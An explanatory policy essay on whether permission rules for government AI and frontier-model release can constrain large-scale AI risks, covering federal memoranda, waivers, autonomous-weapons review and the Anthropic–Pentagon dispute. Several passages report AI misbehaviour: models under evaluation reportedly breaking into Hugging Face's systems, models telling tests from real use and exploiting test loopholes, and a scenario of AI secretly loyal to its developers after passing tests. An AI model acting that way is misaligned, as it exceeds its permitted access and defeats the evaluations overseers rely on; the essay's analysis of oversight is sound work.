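# Can permission rules for government AI constrain the risks of advanced AI?

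## What a permission rule is and what it would have to achieve

A permission rule forbids an act until a named authority, the approver, agrees to it. Building permits and drug approvals work this way. Dozens of US federal agencies issue tens of thousands of permits each year, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures.

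Governments have begun to apply permission rules to artificial intelligence. In the United States, these rules govern how federal agencies use AI, and since June 2026 the federal government has in practice also approved the release of the strongest commercial models. Some researchers fear very large dangers from advanced AI, including AI-assisted biological attacks and AI systems that nobody can reliably stop. Whether permission rules can do much about such dangers depends on what the rules consist of and what they would have to do to count as a constraint.

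### The parts of a permission rule

Open burning is a good example because many American states regulate it in detail. Under Minnesota Statutes, nobody may start an open fire without written permission from the commissioner, a forest officer or an authorized fire warden. That one provision contains a default prohibition, an applicant (whoever wants to light the fire) and an approver.

The approver needs a standard that an application has to pass. The Town of Hudson, NH, publishes New Hampshire's standard for fire permits. The fire must be at least 25 or 50 feet from any structure, depending on the fire's category. The applicant may burn only clean, untreated wood or brush less than five inches thick, must have adequate equipment to control the fire, and must not have more than two burning violations in the past seven years. The weather must be favorable. A warden can measure the distance,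 but "favorable" weather and "adequate" equipment are matters of judgment, and two wardens could disagree about them.

Scope determines which acts need permission and what each permission covers. Minnesota's rule exempts campfires, charcoal grills and any fire started when snow covers the ground. Expiry determines when a permission ends, which can be early. The Vermont Department of Forests, Parks and Recreation tells fire wardens that a permit becomes invalid if its holder breaks the conditions, and Oregon's *ORS 476.380* requires county officials to refuse, revoke or postpone permits when necessary to prevent danger to life or property.

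A waiver excuses a particular case from a rule's requirements. It differs from an exception, such as Minnesota's for campfires, which the legislature wrote into the rule for everybody. For example, according to *Closed Fire Season*, a notice from the small town of Levan, Utah, state law sets a closed season for open fires from June 1 to October 30, and officials can grant exemptions in special circumstances but rarely do.

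The last part of a permission rule is the penalty. Illegal burning in Levan is a class B misdemeanor. The Revised Code of Washington's *Burning permits* (1984) requires a person who burns without a permit, or breaks its terms, to repay the fire district for putting out any resulting fire. A Vermont warden can have such a fire extinguished on the spot, which stops the burning rather than punishing it afterward.

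ACUS defines a permit as any discretionary permission from an agency to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits, provided that the permission is authorized by statute and courts can review it. This applies even if the agency calls the permission a "license" or a "conditional exemption". Permission rules for AI are somewhat broader than this definition, because the approver may be a legislature, and because a government can make its consent necessary in practice without any statute that requires it.

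Permits also vary in how closely the agency examines each applicant. For what ACUS calls a specific permit, the agency gathers facts about one applicant's plan and writes conditions to fit it. With a general permit, the agency approves a category of activity in advance, and anyone who meets the terms can go ahead. ACUS recommends specific permits where an activity's effects are large and vary a lot from case to case, and where the agency needs detailed information. Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, meet all of those criteria. But specific permits cost the agency far more to run, and the strictest ones demand so much of applicants that they come close to prohibition.

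### Bans, conduct rules, disclosure and liability

Under an outright ban, nobody can grant permission. Levan prohibits burning weeds or garbage between June and the end of October, and exemptions are so rare that the rule is very nearly a ban for residents.

A conduct rule tells people how to do a thing and lets them get on with it. Minnesotans may burn dried leaves without a permit if they use a burner, keep combustible material at least five feet away and burn only between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. No official looks at the fire first. (The commissioner does have to approve the burner's design, so there is a permission rule one step further back. Real regulation is often layered like this.)

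Under a disclosure duty, a person must inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Farmers in Levan, for example, can burn fence lines and ditch banks during the closed season as long as they notify the nearest fire department. The department learns where the fire is, but the notice alone doesn't give it the power to forbid the burning.

Liability applies after the harm is done. Anyone who lights a fire in Levan is responsible for the damage it causes, with or without a permit. The prospect of paying may make people careful, but if a house burns down, liability can only provide money to replace it. The law professor Johnston gives the usual justification for permits, which is that damages after the event are inadequate when an activity risks harm that is irreversible or that money cannot compensate.

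Drug regulation shows what that means in practice. The policy report *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how an American company in 1937 shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before inspectors retrieved what was left. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes support for AI licensing to the same worry, that some harms would be too severe to deal with afterwards.

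Prior approval also has drawbacks. It delays careful applicants as well as careless ones, and an approver who refuses too often will block a lot of harmless burning or useful software.

### Two kinds of permission rule for AI

Some AI rules require a government agency to get permission before it uses an AI system, such as one that helps decide who receives a benefit. The permission may come from a senior official in the same agency or from an outside body. For example, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch should need an act of Congress before it deploys advanced AI in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence.

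Other rules require a company to get the government's approval before it releases a model, or even before it develops one. This is licensing, and the United States now has a form of it that the law does not recognize. The executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access, and its competitor OpenAI then limited a launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such steps amount to licensing in all but name.

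A permission rule for government agencies and a license to release a model restrain different parties, though people often confuse them because both involve government approval of an AI model. The rule for agencies leaves a company free to sell the same model to everyone else, and the license doesn't limit what the police may do with it. An approver's good record with one kind of rule is therefore weak evidence about the other.

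### The risks in question

A large-scale AI risk is a risk of harm to at least a whole society, whether through misuse, loss of control or the abuse of state power.

Misuse is the risk with the longest record. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research published up to December 2025, describes a case in which an attacker used a developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is uncertain how much these capabilities raise the real risk, because an attacker would still have to get materials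 and equipment and carry out difficult procedures.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require a system to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and an environment that gives it the opportunity, all at the same time. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities.

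That judgment was soon out of date. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A United Nations expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviewed the incident in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the incident as a case where a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were all present in a real system. This assessment and the earlier one share a leading figure, Yoshua Bengio, so they are not wholly independent. The incident also stopped, unlike the severe scenarios in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. The Panel does not predict that those scenarios will happen, but it does not find the uncertainty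 reassuring.

O'Keefe gives the clearest example of abuse of state power, a hypothetical government system that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies with purchased data, security camera footage and intelligence, then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of previously unnoticed offenses. A malicious government could use it against political opponents and spare allies. Today such a government needs many investigators and prosecutors to cooperate, and some would balk or worry about going to prison themselves. It would not face that obstacle with an AI system built to obey.

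Permission rules can also add to this last risk. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly grants one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other's. Here the danger comes from the approver, and a stricter rule would only give the approver more power.

### Four questions

A rule "meaningfully constrains" a risk if it stops a substantial share of the danger. Whether it does depends on the answers to four questions.

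To constrain a risk, a permission rule has to cover the act that creates the danger. Smith notes that licenses could apply to the computing hardware, to the training of a model or to its deployment, and that a rule for deployment alone may miss earlier dangers, such as a foreign state stealing a model from a badly secured computing cluster. The Hugging Face break-in also happened before deployment, during testing, so a rule that begins at public release would not have covered it.

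For a permission rule to work, the approver must be able to tell a dangerous case from a safe one. A fire warden can do this by walking the field, but it is more difficult for AI evaluators. Bengio and colleagues report that the task is getting harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

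For a permission rule to prevent harm, the approver must recognize the danger and then refuse permission. Oregon's officials have a legal duty to refuse a dangerous fire, but an approver with discretion may see the danger and consent anyway because the project is popular or a superior wants it.

For a permission rule to work, a refusal has to stop the act. The Vermont warden can call the fire department, but a company that may not release a model might go on using it internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the firm, first among the challenges for an approval system. Another developer might also release something similar, and if a model's trained parameters are already public, nobody can recall them.

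As a hypothetical example of how the answers combine, suppose the total danger from some class of AI systems is 100 units, measured by expected harm rather than by the number of applications.

| Question | Invented fraction | Units remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the act? | 0.6 | 60 |
| Does the approver recognize the danger? | 0.5 | 30 |
| Does the approver refuse? | 0.5 | 15 |
| Does the refusal stop the act? | 0.8 | 12 |

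Multiplying the four fractions gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12, so this rule stops 12% of the danger, even though each fraction is at least one half. Doubling either 0.5 would double the result to 24%. Perfect enforcement of refusals would raise the 12% only to 15%, and complete coverage would raise it only to 20%. Reformers should therefore start with the lowest fraction, provided they can raise it.

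Each fraction is conditional on the one before. The second 0.5, for instance, is the share of danger the approver refuses out of the danger that the rule covers and the approver has recognized. An approver's general refusal rate would be the wrong number for that row, because an official might refuse half of all applications and still approve the most dangerous ones, if those come from the most powerful applicants.

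The multiplication also leaves out deterrence. Applicants who know they will need permission may redesign a system before they ask. O'Keefe expects this of federal agencies, which would develop and test systems in the way most likely to persuade Congress to agree. If redesign removed 20 of the 60 covered units before anyone applied, and the later fractions stayed the same, refusals would stop another 8, and the rule would have cut the danger by 28% instead of 12%. But applicants may also learn what the approver looks for and fix only that, or move the risky work somewhere the rule does not reach.

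### Two arguments about permission rules

Critics argue that permission rules are too weak for large-scale AI risks. They say that much of the danger arises before release or where the rules do not apply. Approvers cannot reliably recognize the danger, and they have reasons to consent even when they do. If they refuse, someone else may do the work instead.

Defenders answer with the institution-building argument, that modest rules are worth having because they create the staff, knowledge and legal powers that stronger rules will need. On this view, a rule that does little to reduce danger in its first years can still be worthwhile, because a government that starts from nothing in an emergency will have no one who knows how to judge an application.

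## How federal agencies approve and waive their own use of AI

In the United States, most of the officials who approve the government's use of AI work for the agencies that want to use it. Civilian agencies follow a memorandum from the White House's budget office. The military and intelligence agencies had a separate framework from October 2024 until June 2026, when President Trump rescinded it and ordered officials to write new policies.

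### Which civilian uses need approval

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supervises federal agencies' spending and management for the president. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 covers almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators, and much of it is about getting agencies to adopt AI faster.

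The strict part applies only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include people's civil rights and privacy, their access to housing, credit or government services, their health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB also presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants and detecting fraud in benefit claims. A few are closely related to large-scale AI risks, notably the design or use of hazardous chemicals and biological agents.

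Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on what an agency uses it for. The same model is high-impact when it ranks job applicants but not when it summarizes routine correspondence. That makes sense for harms caused by a decision, such as a wrongly denied benefit, but it is a poor fit for loss of control. If an agency switches to a far more capable model for the same ordinary task, M-25-21 requires no new approval, even if the new model could break into other organizations' computers.

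The term "principal basis" is also open to interpretation. A use can still be high-impact when a human makes the decision, but OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. If a caseworker sees a fraud score alongside a dozen other facts about a claimant, the agency could say that the score is only one input. That might be true, but the caseworker might instead follow the score nearly every time.

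An official who decides that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact has to tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing. Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time. The agency also has to publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

### From testing to a signature

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that flags disability claims as probably fraudulent. Fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the agency has to adopt seven minimum practices.

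| Practice | What the agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Monitoring | Look for changes in performance and for unlawful or harmful effects after deployment |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret this particular system's output |
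| Human oversight | Assign accountability, and add a fail-safe when practicable |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

If the vendor will not share the code or the model, the agency can test the software by sending it queries and examining the answers.

The agency grants permission at the end of the impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and writes down any concerns. Another official reads those comments and signs to accept the risk, and M-25-21 gives the reviewer no power to veto that decision.

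OMB wants agencies to give the power to accept risk to trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people accountable for the program's results. In the example, the approver could be the manager whose performance depends on catching more fraud. A reasonable argument for this is that the manager knows the program and will take the blame if the software fails, but the manager also has the most to gain from approval.

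The agency has to test the fraud detector, but OMB does not specify how many honest claimants the detector may wrongly flag. For example, if it checked a million honest claims and wrongly flagged 2% of them (an invented figure), it would flag 20,000. The signing official decides whether that error rate is acceptable.

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using an AI if they cannot properly reduce its risk, and to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices. Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. OMB can ask to see the evidence, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly accused by an agency's fraud detector would have to sue under some other law.

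### Pilots and waivers

An agency can run a pilot without following all the minimum practices. The chief AI officer has to certify the pilot, which must be of "limited scale and duration", though OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. The people the pilot affects should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

For anything larger, the agency needs a waiver from its chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision. The officer must assess the particular system and find in writing that following a required practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground is easy to defend, for example when delaying an emergency warning system would cost lives. The second is much looser, because almost any test delays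 something, and the agency itself judges which of its operations are critical.

The chief AI officer must report the justification and evidence for each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law and governmentwide policy allow. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, but there is no limit on how many years a waiver can last.

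The chief AI officer, who can refuse waivers, is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Refusing a waiver will therefore slow down a project the officer is supposed to speed up.

### What the public records can show

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, except for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact rules.

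Compliance with earlier federal AI rules was poor. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022), in the Stanford study *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, examined how agencies had carried out two executive orders and a 2020 law. They could publicly verify compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements, and roughly half or more of the agencies had not filed an AI inventory. Some agencies may have complied without any public record, but the rules were meant to inform the public, so that would still have been a failure. After a later review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 agencies to correct their inventories.

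Meanwhile, agencies reported that federal AI use more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That figure measures adoption. To judge the permission rule, we would also want to know how many proposals officials rejected or sent back for changes, which M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish. Even a count of waivers would be hard to interpret, because an agency with none might be following every practice or might have decided that hardly any of its uses are high-impact.

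### Homeland Security's power to waive its own prohibitions

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has its own AI policy, Directive 139-08, which also covers its intelligence offices and national security systems. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that DHS quietly revised the directive in September 2026. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS".

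The officer has to consult relevant colleagues, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. A waiver cannot authorize anything that breaks a law, a regulation or governmentwide policy. The limit set by governmentwide policy is weaker than it sounds, because M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses. If DHS waived one of its own prohibitions for a high-impact use, M-25-21 would still require testing, an impact assessment and a signature, unless the use involved a national security system.

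DHS kept its ban on relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. Because the new waiver power covers prohibited uses in general, the chief AI officer could apparently waive this ban too, unless another law prevents it. Constitutional limits probably would prevent it for arrests and searches, but they may offer less protection to someone who is only applying for a benefit.

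One argument for the waiver power is that nobody can foresee every case when writing a ban, and that a documented exception is better than staff quietly ignoring the rule. But DHS also showed that it can rewrite an overbroad ban. The revised directive clarifies that using AI to translate or transcribe does not count as relying solely on AI output. Everyone can read such a change, and it applies equally to every project.

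The revision also changed when DHS requires human oversight of AI. The January 2025 version required it for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in any significant or final agency decision. DHS now requires it for high-impact uses, and its definition of those uses refers to M-25-21.

### The national security rules before and after June 2026

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, such as a network for military command or intelligence work. President Biden addressed those systems in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and an accompanying framework.

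The framework prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, such as classifying a person as a known or suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep people overseeing it. A chief AI officer could waive those minimum practices, but not the prohibitions.

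On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The replacement is NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, justifies the change on the grounds that NSM-25 was outdated, burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

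NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt AI quickly and to make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It forbids them to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Unlike the 2024 framework, it does not list specific prohibited uses, and the surveillance clause mostly restates existing limits. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their people use AI.

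NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due the same day, so outsiders can know only part of the current rules. Methods for testing national security AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks were due for White House review by October 3.

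The old framework ended the day President Trump signed the memorandum, but its replacement was up to three months away. During that time, agencies had the law, NSPM-11's general principles and whatever internal policies they had kept.

Some of those internal policies are real permission rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8. Programmers may put nonpublic Pentagon information only into generative AI services that run on the department's systems and have its approval. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical to security or safety. This rule is narrow but easy to understand, and it applies before the code goes into use.

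### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known permission rule for AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them.

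Three officials conduct each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary responsible for research joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary responsible for acquisition joins them for the review before fielding. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve every shot.

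These approvers are far more senior than the manager who approves a fraud detector, and they must review the weapon before the Pentagon has spent most of the money on it. However, the directive exempts several kinds of weapon, including some defensive systems that a person supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends heavily on how it is defined. A system that picks targets and has an operator click to approve each one is semi-autonomous and generally needs no senior review, even if the operator has two seconds to decide. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

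NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year after that. As of early December there was no public sign of a new version.

### The GAO's survey of ten military projects

On October 14, 2026, GAO published a study of how the Pentagon carries out its principles for responsible AI. The six principles, set out in a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building. These included systems for identifying targets and processing surveillance.

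Most of the officials reported taking at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

We can't reliably estimate from ten projects what share of the 300 have these problems. If GAO had picked the ten at random, finding problems in four would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. But these were selected cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, so even that range may be misleading. Some projects were also at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know the monitoring plan yet.

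The survey does show that the problems exist. People working on at least four military AI projects said the projects' requirements did not match the department's own principles. Officials have little reason to invent this problem, and some may have been reluctant to admit it.

GAO's findings about the oversight office are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. The Pentagon authorized 10 positions in its Responsible AI Division, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The working council meant to coordinate them stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that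 more collaboration could have eased.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reported that it had done neither by October 22. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts.

The four projects did not necessarily break a permission rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The officials she surveyed could continue without anyone approving the mismatch.

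### Anthropic's contract as a limit on the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to the government can also limit how it is used. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused in advance to let the government use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which in effect made it the approver for those two uses. It could also train Claude to refuse certain tasks, so its limits did not depend entirely on government officials obeying the contract.

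The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced on social media, on February 27, 2026, that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

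Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that statute, finding that the statute did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith.

The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 that this included Anthropic. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon reasonably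 feared the company might stop Claude from performing national security tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the hostile acts listed beside it, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

The ruling applies to Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with other agencies. A separate export-control order from the Commerce Department withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing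 is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December.

The Pentagon has a stronger argument than its choice of statute might suggest. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and a military that relies on a model has good reason to worry that the supplier could change it or that the model might refuse a lawful order mid-operation. Elected officials also seem better placed than a vendor to forbid certain military uses of AI.

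On the other side, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their complaint that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he formally made it and supplied the reasons afterward. They also argued that developers cannot promise to make their products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

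How much a "lawful" use standard limits the Pentagon depends on which uses the law forbids. A statute against a use would bind the Pentagon whether or not the vendor's contract mentioned it. But many limits on military AI are executive policies, which the executive branch can change on its own, as President Trump did when he rescinded NSM-25 little more than three months after the break with Anthropic. For a use that no statute forbids, a vendor's refusal may be one of the few obstacles that the executive branch cannot remove on its own.

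Anthropic's refusal kept the Pentagon from getting Claude on the terms it wanted, but the Pentagon could turn to other vendors. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. A single vendor can therefore prevent little when its competitors are willing to sell, although the agreements do not show that the Pentagon has used another company's model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

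NSPM-11 then reversed the arrangement, so that vendors need the government's permission. It tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies.

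Agency heads can make exceptions where national security requires the relationship. Each exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must personally report it in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. M-25-21 assigns the duty to report a waiver to a less senior official.

### The 2027 defense authorization bill

Congress could write limits on military AI into law, and would usually do so through the annual defense authorization bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version for fiscal 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

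One of the Senate committee's main AI provisions, section 917, would make autonomous systems easier to field. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the section would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The House bill has no equivalent. Putting the testers in the same command as the people who want the weapons could speed up the work of both groups, but the testers would then report to someone with an interest in the results.

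Without waiting for the bill, Hegseth ordered officials on September 30 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can create such a command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Congress therefore has some power of approval over the command, but well short of O'Keefe's proposal that it approve particular high-risk uses of AI.

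The bill's prospects are poor. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, and that disputes over total spending and military action against Iran stood in the way. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the new command in the bill as uncertain. Democrats take over the committees in both chambers when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the current Congress has not passed the bill by then, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

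## The proposal that Congress approve high-risk government AI

Almost everyone who can approve the federal government's use of AI, or waive the rules for it, works for the president. In May 2026 Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed requiring congressional approval for the uses most open to abuse. He argues that presidents have always depended on people who can refuse an unlawful order, and that AI could end this dependence.

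### How Congress would approve a system

Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", the areas where it wants to approve AI before the executive branch uses it. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, but does not offer a full list. Many agencies would have no protected uses. The law would then ban AI in the listed areas unless another statute allowed it.

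Congress would lift the ban in advance for systems unlikely to threaten liberty. O'Keefe suggests narrow AI, which he thinks would not replace enough civil servants to be destabilizing. A program that reads license plates would presumably qualify, even though police can use one to do extensive tracking. Congress would also preapprove development and testing, because an agency must build a system before presenting it for approval. Congress would pay generously for prototypes, partly so that vendors would take part despite the risk of rejection.

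When a prototype was ready, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the models, the safeguards, the test results, who could operate the system and for what purposes, and which later changes the agency wanted to be free to make. The committees would already have heard about the project during development and could have asked for particular tests. After negotiating and amending, Congress would pass an ordinary bill for the president to sign. The bill would cover only that system, and the ban would still apply to all others.

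Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Many violations could go unpunished because they weren't willful. For example, an official whose lawyers had advised that a system was exempt would have a good defense.

O'Keefe compares this proposal to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. The Senate confirms only those officials because it has no time to vet everyone. But if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

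Congress would need its own experts to judge these systems. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs and a smaller nonpartisan group. The office would check tests by agencies and outside evaluators, perhaps run some of its own, and let members try prototypes in a secure setting. He does not want Congress to depend on executive bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment for this kind of work, but defunded it.

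### The people a president needs

Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes three ways that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. An AI system's developers could secretly make it loyal to themselves, with that loyalty taking effect only after the system had passed its tests and entered military service. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design to overpower everyone else.

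O'Keefe is mainly worried about loyal replacements. To see why the size of the staff matters, suppose a scheme needs 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If AI does most of the work and the scheme needs only three people, the chance falls to about 27%. Real people are not independent, because a president can pick loyalists and staff take their cue from one another, so 88% is probably too high. One refusal also may not stop the scheme.

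The deployment of about 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025 shows how this check works in practice. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the military to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or a statute expressly allows it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025), everyone at an early Army briefing agreed that the act would bind the Guard once it was under federal command. The training slides listed 12 forbidden functions. The Defense Department's top leadership then issued an instruction, at first only orally, that a constitutional exception allowed four of them, including crowd control and traffic control. The troops went on to perform those functions. They had been trained to report violations, but the court found no known reports.

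One general, Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force, opposed a plan for a show of force in a city park on Father's Day, partly because the park would be full of people. A Homeland Security official questioned his loyalty to the country. Sherman's objection may have changed the plan, but the operation still took place, on July 7 instead, with the troops stationed outside the park.

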